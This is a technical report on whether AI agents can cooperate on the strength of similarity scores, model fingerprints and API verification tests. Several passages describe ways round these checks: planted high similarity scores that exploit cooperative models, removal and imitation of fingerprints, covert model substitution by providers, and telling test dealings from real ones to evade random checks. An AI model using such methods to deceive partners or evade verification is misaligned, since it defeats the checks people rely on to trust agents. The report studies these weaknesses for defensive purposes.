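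In the long run, a strategy takes over if, against each rival, it earns more whenever at least half the population uses it and the rest use that rival. When players recognise their own kind perfectly, the strategy that takes over cooperates with its own kind and punishes everyone else. Everyone ends up using it and therefore cooperating, so the outcome is efficient.

With imperfect recognition, the winning strategy acts as if half the population were still using something else. Let *p* be the probability of the signal when both players use the same strategy, and *q* its probability when they don't. If payoffs are additive, the strategy picks the move that maximises

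(*p* − *q*) × benefit to the other player − (*p* + *q*) × cost to oneself

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other agent 2, this means cooperating only after a signal more than three times as likely to come from the same strategy as from a different one. The earlier pass-or-fail test needed a ratio of only 2 to keep cooperation in equilibrium. Gauthier's comparison, with accidental exploitation counted, also gives a ratio of 3 when half the population are conditional cooperators. A test that passes 90% of copies and 40% of defectors has a ratio of 2.25, so it can sustain cooperation for a while, but defection wins in the long run. If the test passes only 25% of defectors, the ratio rises to 3.6 and cooperation wins.

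The winners continue to punish false alarms even after every other strategy has died out, so some of the benefit of cooperation is permanently lost. The loss can be greater if players are also able to hurt one another. Suppose they have a third move, an attack, which earns them 0.5 less than defecting and takes 2 from the other player. With a signal that is right 70% of the time, players following the rule above defect against those who seem the same and attack those who seem different. Everyone uses the same strategy, but the 30% of readings that are wrong lead to attacks, so players earn 0.25 on average. Without any signal, they would all defect and earn 1. At 95% accuracy, they would cooperate with those who seem the same and earn about 1.83.

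Levine and Pesendorfer found the same pattern in a trading game, where middling accuracy could be worse than none. The abstract of the published version, *The evolution of cooperation through imitation* (2007), however, links more accurate information to more efficient outcomes. In the example with attacks, outcomes become more efficient when accuracy rises from 70% to 95%, but not when it rises from nothing to 70%.

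Imitators are as harmful here as in the difference game. If one available strategy can imitate any other, the whole population ends up making the least self-sacrificing move, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is defection, even if the imitating strategy can't recognise any others.

A weak signal becomes more useful if the players meet more than once. Block and Levine showed that direct evidence of a partner's intentions and observation of its past moves reinforce each other. Suppose two players know that they will play the running Prisoner's Dilemma for exactly *T* rounds, where the standard argument leads to defection throughout. Before the first round, each receives a signal that never flags a copy of its own strategy and flags a different strategy with probability *q*. Their strategy is to defect from the start if the signal flags the other player, and otherwise to cooperate until the other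 defects.

The most tempting deviation is to follow this strategy until the last round and then defect, which gains 1. But if the partner detects the difference at the start, the deviator loses the benefits of cooperation in every round. In a game of *T* rounds, where *T* is at least two, cooperation holds if the detection rate *q* is at least 1/(*T* + 2). The required rate is therefore one twelfth for ten rounds, compared with one half for a one-round game.

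### When the players have different roles

A buyer and a seller have different moves, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for their policies to be similar. The folk theorem for difference games still applies to them, since the score in its construction only has to indicate whether they are using an agreed pair of policies. The uniqueness theorem and its protection against unfair terms don't apply, because the buyer can't respond to a bad deal by copying the seller.

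Block and Levine handle different roles by comparing codes of conduct. A code describes how people in every role should act, including roles its owner doesn't have. The buyer and seller are "the same" if they agree that the buyer should pay on time and the seller should deliver what was ordered. This definition is sensible, but it gives imitators another opening. A seller's agent can match the buyer's code perfectly on how buyers should act without giving anything up, because it will never be a buyer. So the score has to depend heavily on what the seller's agent will do as a seller.

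### Who computes the score

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* suggests that a mediator who wants the agents to cooperate might supply the similarity score, or that agents might see that their policies come from the same code base. It doesn't explain how to measure the difference between two real AI agents. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tried two methods on five language models. The researchers calculated scores, mostly from how often two models gave the same answers, and asked each model to rate its similarity to another after reading that model's answers and reasoning.

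The methods disagreed most on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The models often gave different answers on it, but still rated one another as at least 62% similar. Across all the tests, their ratings depended more on which model was judging than on which was being judged. That is a bad sign for scores that models produce themselves, because a rating that depends little on the partner will barely change if the partner starts to defect.

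Sometimes only one agent can see the score. In groups of three or more, that agent can warn the others. Block and Levine proved that, under suitable conditions, players share such information truthfully in equilibrium. A cheater might accuse its accuser in return. Their earlier paper avoids this problem by assuming that everyone knows who can observe whom. If A can check B but B can't check A, and each accuses the other, the group knows that B is lying.

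A principal may also be able to tamper with the score. In the threshold example with *G* = 3, suppose one principal can make its partner's reading come out as 0 in a fraction *f* of interactions. Its best deviation is to submit a threshold of one half, so that its own agent always defects. The partner cooperates whenever the tampering works and half the time when it doesn't, so the deviating principal gets 2.5 + 1.5*f* on average. Cooperation breaks down when *f* exceeds one third.

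## Language models told how similar they are

A language model can be given a similarity score as a sentence in its prompt. In the difference game of *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, a principal who submits a less cooperative policy changes the score their partner sees. But a score in a prompt is fixed before the models choose, so defecting doesn't change it. A model that considers only the effects of its own move therefore has no reason to cooperate, whatever the score. Yet most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated when the score was high.

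### Cooperation at each score

The researchers gave nine models the payoffs of the running Prisoner's Dilemma and told each to maximise its own points. They also told each model what percentage similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and that the other agent saw this information too. Each model then gave a probability for each move. The researchers collected ten answers from each model at each percentage.

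At first, each model was told only that it was X% similar to its opponent. In some answers, the models took this to mean similarity in style or values, and in others, the chance that the two agents' answers would be correlated. The final wording therefore defined similarity as how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions when they face the same strategic problem.

When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. In their work on the CoopEval benchmark, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had already found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas.

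Six of the nine models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected when the prompt gave a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated when it gave 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok changed over several steps.

Of the other three models, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed the two moves throughout and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

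Each score is based on ten answers, so a figure such as 70% could easily be off by 15 percentage points. The nine models also don't include the most capable ones of 2026, because the researchers kept costs down.

The differences between models leave the cooperative ones open to exploitation. If Kimi K2.6 and GPT 5.4 mini both learn that they are 100% similar, Kimi cooperates and gets 0, while GPT defects and gets 3. A principal who knew how Kimi responds to high scores would do best to submit GPT.

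### Evidence and causes

The difference game avoids the philosophical dispute over cooperating with one's own copy, but a score that is already fixed brings it back. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken, while *causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best expected effects. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an AI agent plays against an identical copy of itself.

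The evidential argument is that the two copies will make the same choice, so each agent's choice is evidence of what its copy will do. Either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each. Neither can get the payoff of 3 that makes defection tempting, so by this argument both should cooperate.

The causal argument is that one copy's choice has no effect on the other's, so defecting adds 1 to a copy's payoff whatever the other does. It can also be foolish to choose an action because it would be a good sign. In one of the test questions that Kundu and colleagues used, a gene causes both heart attacks and waking up late. Waking up late would then be a bad sign, but setting an alarm wouldn't protect anyone's heart. On the causal view, cooperating with a copy is the same mistake.

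A defender of evidential reasoning can reply that the two cases differ. People who set an alarm because of this argument know why they are getting up early, so doing so is no longer evidence about their genes. But an agent's copy goes through the same argument and reaches the same conclusion, so their choices stay linked however long they think.

Evidential reasoners also earn more against their own copies than causal reasoners do, 2 each instead of 1. A causal reasoner would answer that they earn more because they face a cooperator, and that each could have earned 3 by defecting. An evidential reasoner would respond that an agent disposed to defect would have faced a defector. Neither side has a decisive argument, and Kundu and colleagues don't expect to settle the question.

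Both kinds of argument appeared in the models' written reasoning. In one answer at a similarity score of 100%, GPT 5.4 mini wrote that defection gives a higher payoff against either move and concluded that a player who reasons the same way will defect too. It used the similarity only to predict its partner's move, after it had already ruled out cooperation. The cooperating models used the similarity earlier, to work out the payoff from each of their own moves.

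Claude Haiku 4.5 gave both arguments at a score of 80%. At 100%, it argued that an identical reasoner would also see that defection is dominant. This may be why its cooperation collapsed at the highest scores, since the argument implies that a more similar partner is more certain to defect.

Kundu and colleagues used another language model to check the models' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Self-interest was prominent in all models and at all similarity scores, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Arguments from the symmetry between the players became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of answers. If the written reasoning is accurate, the models cooperated because they calculated that doing so would increase their own payoffs.

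Future models may respond more to being told they are similar. Kundu and colleagues cite an evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 in which Anthropic found that more capable models tended to favour evidential reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues note that other researchers have found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas. The two trends are compatible, because an evidential reasoner has no reason to cooperate with a partner it knows nothing about.

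### Similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues turned the evidential argument into an equilibrium concept. Suppose both players in a symmetric game follow the same strategy, and one considers switching. That player assumes that its partner will make the same switch with probability *s* and otherwise keep the original strategy. The original strategy is a *similarity equilibrium* if no switch would raise the player's expected payoff under this assumption.

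In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2. A player who considers defecting expects the partner to defect too with probability *s*, which pays 1, and to keep cooperating otherwise, which pays 3. The expected payoff is

*s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3 − 2*s*

This is no more than 2 if *s* is at least one half. Starting from mutual defection, which gives each player 1, a player who considers cooperating expects 2*s*, which is more than 1 if *s* is above one half. Cooperation is therefore the only similarity equilibrium when *s* is above one half, and defection is the only one when *s* is below one half.

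When *s* is 0, the definition matches that of a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. When *s* is 1, the players choose the shared strategy that gives them the highest payoff.

The threshold is one half, the same as for the chance of another round in tit-for-tat, because in both cases defecting gains 1 and may lose 2. But a tit-for-tat player responds to a defection, while here the player only expects its partner to have made the same choice. At high similarity, the concept also removes mutual defection as an equilibrium, which no transparency map can do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It does this by changing what players assume when they consider switching, and a causal reasoner would reject the new assumption.

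In games with the additive payoffs of the running example, the threshold equals the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the partner. If cooperating still costs 1, the threshold falls to 20% when the partner gains 5 and to 10% when the partner gains 10. With these payoffs, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma nearly always cooperated once the score reached a level between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the original payoffs by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and it made no real difference to the models' behavior. When the researchers let Gemini reason longer about the original game, it switched sharply at about 50% instead of changing gradually.

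The theory predicted the models' choices less well with three players. In this game, each player can contribute one unit to a pool, which grows by half before the three share it equally. Each contribution therefore takes 1 unit from the contributor and gives 0.5 to every player, including the contributor. If each of the other two would make the same choice with probability *s*, contributing changes a player's expected payoff by *s* − 0.5, so the threshold is again one half. Only Gemini contributed at high rates when told the similarity was 60% or more. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude never contributed.

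Kundu and colleagues point out that at a score of 50%, there is only a 25% chance that both of the other players join in. But a player also benefits when only one of them joins in, so this doesn't justify a higher threshold.

### What the percentage means

Similarity equilibrium treats the similarity score, *s*, as the probability that the partner makes the same switch. The models had to decide for themselves what a "70% similar" partner would do the other 30% of the time, and most often they assumed it would defect. Under that assumption, cooperating earns 2*s* and defecting earns 1, so cooperating earns more when *s* is above 50%.

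In a few answers, the models assumed instead that the partner would do the opposite of what they did. Defecting then earns 3 − 2*s*, and cooperating earns more only if the similarity score is above 75%. At a score of 60%, cooperating earns more under the first assumption (1.2 against 1), but defecting earns more under the second (1.8 against 1.2). The difference in assumptions may be one reason the models switched at different scores.

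Two agents can have a high agreement rate even if neither's choice is evidence about the other's. If each independently cooperates 90% of the time, they will make the same move 82% of the time, but even an evidential reasoner should defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout this report, such a reasoner should cooperate only if its partner is more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate when the reasoner cooperates than when it defects.

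The wording also affected some models. When the researchers described the agents as 30% different instead of 70% similar, Gemini and GPT behaved much as before, but Claude now defected at every score and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%. In another test, the researchers told the models that a similarity score existed but was not available. This was enough for Gemini, Grok and Qwen to cooperate.

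### Scores from real tests

Kundu and colleagues then replaced the invented percentages with scores for real pairs of models. They used five models (Gemini, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemma) and 150 questions from each of four tests. The tests covered moral choices, personality, decision theory and expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam).

The computed scores were agreement rates, and the judged scores were the models' own ratings, based on the other model's answers, its reasoning or both. A model was not shown its own answers when it judged, and it was not told that the rating would matter later. The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma, given only the resulting number. The table shows their average payoffs.

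| Test | Computed score | Judged from answers and reasoning | Judged from answers | Judged from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Decision theory | 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Expert knowledge | 1.02 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 1.57 |

Each decision to cooperate lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, so the average payoff is 1 plus the share of cooperative decisions. The average payoff with computed scores from the moral and personality tests therefore implies cooperation about 72% of the time. Kundu and colleagues describe this as 72% of optimal welfare, counting mutual defection as zero. In a rough comparison with the arrangements that Tewolde and colleagues tested, only enforceable contracts did better. Computed scores from the knowledge exam produced almost no cooperation.

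These averages are weak evidence of whether the scores identified cooperative partners. On the knowledge exam, two models that disagree cannot both be right, so a low score mostly reflects gaps in their knowledge. On the moral test, two models that answered at random would agree about half the time, and some of the questions are very easy. One asks whether a surgeon should follow the correct procedures or make a critical mistake. Two models could agree on this and still differ on whether to defect.

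GPT 5.4 mini is the clearest example. Apart from the computed scores on the knowledge exam, every pair of models scored between 62% and 99% on every test, so GPT counted as fairly similar to models that cooperate at high scores, although it had defected at every score in the first experiment. If GPT always defected here too, and the other four models always cooperated, the average payoff would be exactly 1.80, the highest figure in the table. GPT would get 3 against each of the other models, and each of them would get 0 against GPT.

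A more relevant test might have distinguished GPT from the other models. Kundu and colleagues designed one in which they ask each model how it would play at every similarity score, but they did not use it to compute scores for these matches. Even that test would help only if the models' play matched their answers.

### Cooperating on coin tosses

In a separate experiment, the researchers again chose the percentages themselves but told the models that each score came from a particular test. They described ten possible sources and urged the models to think hard about how relevant the source was. Which source they named made little difference. Claude cooperated at high rates from 60% upward with every source. When they had named no source, it went back to always defecting at the highest scores.

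Two of the ten sources were pure chance. In one, an outside process tossed a fair coin repeatedly for each agent, and the score was the share of tosses on which the two sequences matched. The models knew that nothing they wrote affected the results. Even so, Gemini and Claude cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised that coin tosses and die rolls were irrelevant, but at a score of 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. GPT defected, as it did with every source.

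Kundu and colleagues compare this to a finding that people tend to be more helpful to strangers who share their birthday. Anyone who controls the score can therefore get an AI agent to cooperate without being similar to it in any way. A principal whose agent always defects could present a high score from an irrelevant test, or invent one, and earn 3 instead of 1. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde describes this kind of cooperation as poorly grounded and calls for tests with inputs that someone might manipulate.

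The models' own similarity scores can mislead them even without manipulation. On the knowledge exam, where the models most overrated their similarity, their average payoff rose from 1.02 with computed scores to 1.62 with their own. They gave lower ratings when they saw only the other model's answers, but not when they saw only its reasoning. Seeing another model's reasoning seems to make it look more similar than its decisions justify.

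### Inferring similarity from behavior

Agents can also estimate similarity from what they have seen each other do. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that language-model agents that plan ahead consistently settle into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. According to Kundu and colleagues, these agents see complete histories instead of a score, either of the two agents' earlier rounds together or of how each played against the same computer-controlled characters.

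When agents have played earlier rounds together, they may cooperate out of ordinary reciprocity rather than because of their similarity. Having each agent play separately against the same characters avoids this problem, since neither agent's past moves were a response to the other.

The proposed explanation is that these agents behave like *embedded Bayesian agents*, a theoretical model that Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues developed in 2025. A standard agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions but treats its own choice as coming from outside that world. An embedded agent is also uncertain about its own program, and predicts its own actions along with everything else. Language models are similar in that they predict their own outputs the same way they predict the text they receive.

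If such an agent has seen its partner act as it did in similar situations, its own choice is evidence about the partner's. Suppose it is 70% confident that its partner makes decisions the same way, and thinks the partner will otherwise defect. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, it expects 1.4 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. If the partner then behaves differently in a few situations and the agent's confidence falls to 40%, it expects only 0.8 from cooperating, so it defects.

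The 2025 paper argues that it is reasonable to expect some similarity from the start, because AI agents may share a base model or may have arrived separately at the same solution to a common problem. A world of similar agents is also simpler to describe than one of dissimilar agents, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses will treat its own choices as at least weak evidence about others' choices. But weak evidence is not enough in the running example, a Prisoner's Dilemma where the threshold is one half.

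The paper defines two kinds of equilibrium for these agents. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best given how similar the agents really are. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each policy is the best given what the agent believes about itself, the others and the links between them. The paper proves that embedded Bayesian agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if the true description of their world is among the hypotheses they consider.

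The subjective kind is a weaker guarantee because some beliefs may never be tested. Two agents that always cooperate never find out whether the other would have defected too if one of them had. Each may believe that it would, and they may cooperate indefinitely even if this belief is false. An agent that discovered it was false could then exploit its partner for at least one round.

### The same model or the same reasoning

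Agents that run on the same model have reason to expect similar choices from each other, but the shared model may matter only as evidence that they reason alike. Za, Panos and Čuhel tested this in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (2026), using seven leading models and more than 200,000 decisions. When the other agent's choices would match their own, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves. Their apparent favouritism towards themselves therefore came from expecting the two agents to choose alike.

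An evidential reasoner should respond this way, because agents built on the same model can still choose differently. Kundu and colleagues point out that two such agents are exact copies only if they also have the same instructions, surrounding software and numerical precision in their weights.

Za and colleagues found that the same instruction to be "rational" shifted the behavior of different model families in opposite directions. They also found that a model's answers in five to ten trial scenarios were enough to predict about half of the variation in its behavior in new scenarios, and 70% in the best case. A prospective partner might learn more from such a forecast than from a similarity score, because the forecast concerns what the model does. But the forecast could be wrong if a principal changed the model's instructions after the trials.

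## Model cards, weight fingerprints and proofs of identity

A forecast based on trials is useful to a partner only if the partner later deals with the same model that was tested. The simplest evidence is a statement from whoever runs the agent. That statement could be false, so a partner may also look for traits of the model that are harder to imitate, or ask for cryptographic evidence of which model is running.

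### What agents declare about themselves

A *model card* is a document in which a developer describes a model, including where it came from and what it is for. Often nobody checks it. Hugging Face, a website for sharing open models, hosts nearly three million of them, and developers can choose whether to name the parent model that theirs was built from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models there have no documented parent.

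Agents now publish cards for one another too. Google released the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in 2025 to let agents from different companies delegate work to each other. More than 150 organisations support it. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), each agent has an *agent card*, a file at a fixed web address that lists who the agent is, what it can do and how to reach it. The protocol doesn't give other agents access to that agent's model, tools, memory or plans. A buyer's agent might learn that a seller's agent quotes prices, but not which model it uses to calculate them.

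Some entries on a card are easy to check. If an agent claims that it can stream its results, the first request will show whether it can. A promise to deal fairly is harder to check, because an agent may keep it until breaking it becomes worthwhile.

An attacker can also forge a card by copying a trusted agent's card and changing only the address, so that requests go to the attacker. Version 1.0 of the protocol, completed in March 2026, specifies how to sign a card cryptographically. The signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of the key signed it. But as Ghumare points out, the reader must still decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the key. A dishonest organisation can sign a false card, though if it keeps the same key, others can link a record of its conduct to that key.

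Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found that unofficial resellers of access to commercial models often seemed to misstate which model they were providing. They tested 24 services, each advertised as a particular model, from three resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, and another three differed substantially from the official version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37% through the resellers.

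### When a declaration is credible

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it doesn't lower the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything. Cheap talk can be informative when both sides want the same thing, as when two agents need to agree on a file format. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, though, every agent gains 2 if its partner cooperates, whether or not the agent plans to cooperate itself. A defector would make the same promises as a cooperator, so the partner should ignore them.

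Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a signal can be credible if it is easier for honest senders to produce than for dishonest ones. In his example, employers can learn something about workers from their degrees, even if the workers learned nothing while earning them, because more productive workers find a degree easier to earn.

Suppose agents in the running Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate only with partners that hold a certificate. A certificate raises a cooperator's payoff from 1 to 2 and a defector's from 1 to 3, before subtracting what it takes to obtain one. The certificate therefore distinguishes cooperators from defectors only if obtaining it lowers a cooperator's payoff by no more than 1 and a defector's by at least 2. For example, if the reductions are 0.5 for cooperators and 2.5 for defectors, a cooperator ends up with 1.5, while a defector would get 0.5 with a certificate and 1 without.

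Charging everyone the same price doesn't work, because being trusted is worth more to defectors than to cooperators. At a price of 1.5, only defectors would buy the certificate. A refundable deposit can make the certificate more expensive for defectors than for cooperators. If an agent loses a deposit of 5 whenever someone proves that it defected, and half of all defections are proven, the deposit costs a defector 2.5 on average and a cooperator almost nothing.

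*Verifiable disclosure* is evidence that a sender can withhold but not falsify, so a defector can't use it to pass as a cooperator. If everyone knows that cooperators can easily provide the evidence, a partner can treat silence as a sign of defection. Silence is less informative when honest agents also have reasons for it, such as confidential prices in their instructions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Information Asymmetries and Transparency* therefore invites research on how agents could reveal and verify private information conditionally.

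### Secret handshakes

Even a mark that anyone could copy can help cooperators for a while. The economist Arthur Robson described this effect, the *secret handshake*, in 1990. As *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) explains, a few newcomers enter a population stuck in an inefficient equilibrium and send a message that the others don't see or can't benefit from seeing. The newcomers treat the others as the others treat one another, but when two newcomers meet, they play the moves that make them both better off.

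Handshakers show a mark and cooperate only with partners that also show it. In a population of defectors, they would earn 1 against a defector and 2 against each other, so they would do better than the defectors however few handshakers there were.

The trouble starts with mimics, which show the mark but always defect. A mimic gets 3 from a handshaker, which gets 0. If *h* is the share of handshakers in the population and *k* the share of mimics, the average payoffs are

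- 1 + *h* − *k* for a handshaker
- 1 + 2*h* for a mimic
- 1 for a defector without the mark.

Handshakers thus earn more than ordinary defectors only while they outnumber mimics, and they always earn less than mimics. With 30% handshakers and 10% mimics, handshakers earn 1.2 and mimics 1.6. If types that earn more spread, mimics eventually make the mark worthless, and cooperators need a new one.

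Mimics are no threat in games where exploiting a cooperator doesn't pay. If two companies gain most by both adopting a new technical standard, an agent that breaks its promise to adopt it makes itself worse off. Even in these games, a handshake can fail if the existing population already uses every available message, or reacts to a new message in a way that harms the newcomers. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) raises another difficulty. An agent that already knows its own circumstances is unlikely to join a handshake that would make it worse off, even if agents gain from it on average.

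An identifying mark stays useful longer if it is harder to copy. A mimic can copy a phrase or a logo immediately, but traits that come from billions of trained weights may be harder to copy.

### Fingerprints from weights

A *weight fingerprint* is a short summary of a model's weights that can identify the model and others derived from it. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares two models as follows:

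1. It matches up the parts of the models that do the same job, such as a particular matrix in the tenth layer.
2. It reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each large matrix. The positions depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so the tool reads the same places in any two models of the same shape.
3. It calculates the *cosine similarity* of the two samples, which is 1 if their numbers are in the same proportions and near 0 if they are unrelated.
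4. It makes several other comparisons, such as how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer.
5. It turns the results into a probability that one model derives from the other. It reports a match at 90% or more, and calls the evidence inconclusive between 50% and 90%.

For a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about two minutes and a download of 100 to 300 megabytes, instead of the full 15 gigabytes. It works because separate training runs produce unrelated weights, while *fine-tuning* (further training of a finished model) usually changes them only slightly. *Quantisation*, which stores each weight with less precision, also has little effect. A quantised copy of the model Mistral 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

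The tool made no mistakes in a test with 13 derived models and 107 unrelated pairs. With so few cases, the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3%, and the true rate of missed matches about 20%.

Other weight fingerprints are simpler or more robust. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a single number from each layer. The fingerprint in *SELF* (2025) still linked a model to its original after fine-tuning had seriously damaged its performance. To hide a model's origin, someone can reorder or rotate its weights without changing its answers. This defeats direct comparison of the weights, but some measures are unaffected. No weight fingerprint can detect *distillation*, where a new model learns to imitate another's outputs, because the two models' weights have no connection.

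These methods are meant to catch people who copy a model and disguise the copy, so they are designed to survive fine-tuning. This is a drawback for a partner who wants to predict an agent's conduct, since fine-tuning alone may turn a cooperator into a defector. In Bin Adil and Aamir's test, one fine-tuned model had a similarity of 0.9998 with its parent, and the tool classified it as a quantised copy. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to capture the finer differences left by later training as well. But any weight fingerprint requires access to the weights, and the partner must still find out whether the agent is running those weights.

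### Fingerprints from outputs

A partner that can only query a model can look for a fingerprint in its answers. The tester chooses questions that models tend to answer differently, records how known models answer them, and trains a classifier to recognise each model. It then asks the unknown model the same questions and looks for the closest match. One tool, LLMmap, distinguishes 52 models with a few specially written questions. *AgentProv* (2026) instead records which tools a model chooses when several would do the same job.

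Developers can also implant a fingerprint by training a model to give a secret answer to a secret question. Later changes to the model may weaken the fingerprint. In *KinGuard* (2026), fine-tuning completely erased one implanted fingerprint, but another, which the model had learned as a body of knowledge, survived much better. *SIF* (2026) tested a fingerprint for a model that handles both images and text. The fingerprint was still recognisable 89% of the time after quantisation to 8 bits per weight, but only 49% at 4 bits.

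Deliberate removal is more effective. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested attacks available to a host that has a model's weights but doesn't know the secret questions. By filtering questions or altering answers, they evaded eight of ten fingerprinting schemes every time and the other two 94% and 65% of the time, mostly with little loss of quality.

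When agents use fingerprints to find cooperative partners, the main danger is forgery. An agent seeking cooperation has little reason to remove a trusted fingerprint, because its partners would then stop cooperating. Removal matters when agents use fingerprints to avoid known defectors.

### Does an API serve the model it names?

Most people use large models through an API, which lets their software send questions to a provider and receive answers. The provider could save money by serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test to detect this substitution. The test requires a trusted copy of the advertised model.

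The tester sends the same 25 prompts to the API and the trusted copy, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. Each prompt asks the model to continue a fragment of Wikipedia text for up to 50 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The test counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token. It adds the average count for pairs of answers from the API to the average for pairs from the trusted copy, then subtracts twice the average for pairs with one answer from each.

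If both sources serve the same model, the result should be close to zero. Suppose two answers from the same source agree in 12 positions on average, but answers from different sources agree in only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To find out whether chance could explain this, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

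In simulations with models that had been quantised or given a hidden statistical mark, the median detection rate was 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Each test cost less than a dollar.

The test also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. So training a model to defect in one situation may also change its answers in other situations, and a partner might notice those changes without seeing the model in the situation where it defects. An added instruction that applies only in that situation might not change the model's answers elsewhere.

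*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) got weaker results when it applied the test to smaller quantised models. The detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is no better than chance. The test could also show a difference between two honest providers that ran the same model with different software.

Legitimate changes to a service are a serious problem for these tests, which can wrongly flag them as model substitutions. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined services in which AI agents write code. Providers of these services may, for example, change the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) or switch off the model's reasoning mode. Gao and colleagues' test rejected every honest service that had switched reasoning off. AgentProv had detected every substitution among 630 pairs of models in its own evaluation, but in *CertClaim*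 it wrongly flagged 20% of honest services even in their default configuration. Collecting more answers makes such errors more likely, because the differences between honest services are real and more data makes them easier to detect.

One test of a provider's claim about which model it serves lists every permitted configuration in advance and compares the service with each one. It rejects the claim only if no configuration explains all the evidence. With the cutoff set to wrongly reject 1% of honest services, the test caught 97% of substitutes on average. It was least reliable at detecting models made by blending a small amount of an older version into the advertised one.

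A provider might also use a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) tests for this by calculating how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. Legitimate changes in settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the method adjusts for a common shift and then counts the answers that still look unusual.

When a cheaper model answered 10% of 200 requests, this method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. Each test cost under 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes of computing. But in one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the method detected nothing even with 400 requests.

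A principal might use a trusted model for routine dealings and a defecting one when the stakes are high. Random checks would miss the defecting model unless the checks looked like high-stakes dealings. Lu and colleagues found that a simple text classifier, given ten leaked tests, could recognise at least 99.6% of tests made from invented coding tasks but at most 1.1% of tests made from real software problems.

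### Imitating a fingerprint

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, fine-tuned small models to pass for larger models of the same family. The fine-tuning hardly changed the small models' abilities, but it greatly improved their results on fingerprint tests. One small Gemma model passed the LLMmap test as a larger Gemma model 12% of the time before fine-tuning and 95% of the time after, slightly more often than the larger model itself.

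Suppose the larger model is a conditional cooperator and the imitation is a defector. As before, a test can support cooperation in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example only if the larger model passes at least twice as often as the imitation. The table shows the ratio of their pass rates for three tests.

| Test | Gemma | Qwen2 | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 0.97 | 1.07 | 1.14 |
| Classifier of writing style | 1.69 | 1.38 | 1.21 |
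| Model Equality Testing | 4.29 | 2.42 | 1.61 |

Only Model Equality Testing reaches a ratio of 2, and it does so for only two of the three families. Its figures appear to come from about 30 trials each, so they are rough.

LLMmap detected nearly all imitations of a model from another family, while the style classifier accepted more than 95% of them. A partner would therefore do better to combine several tests than to rely on one.

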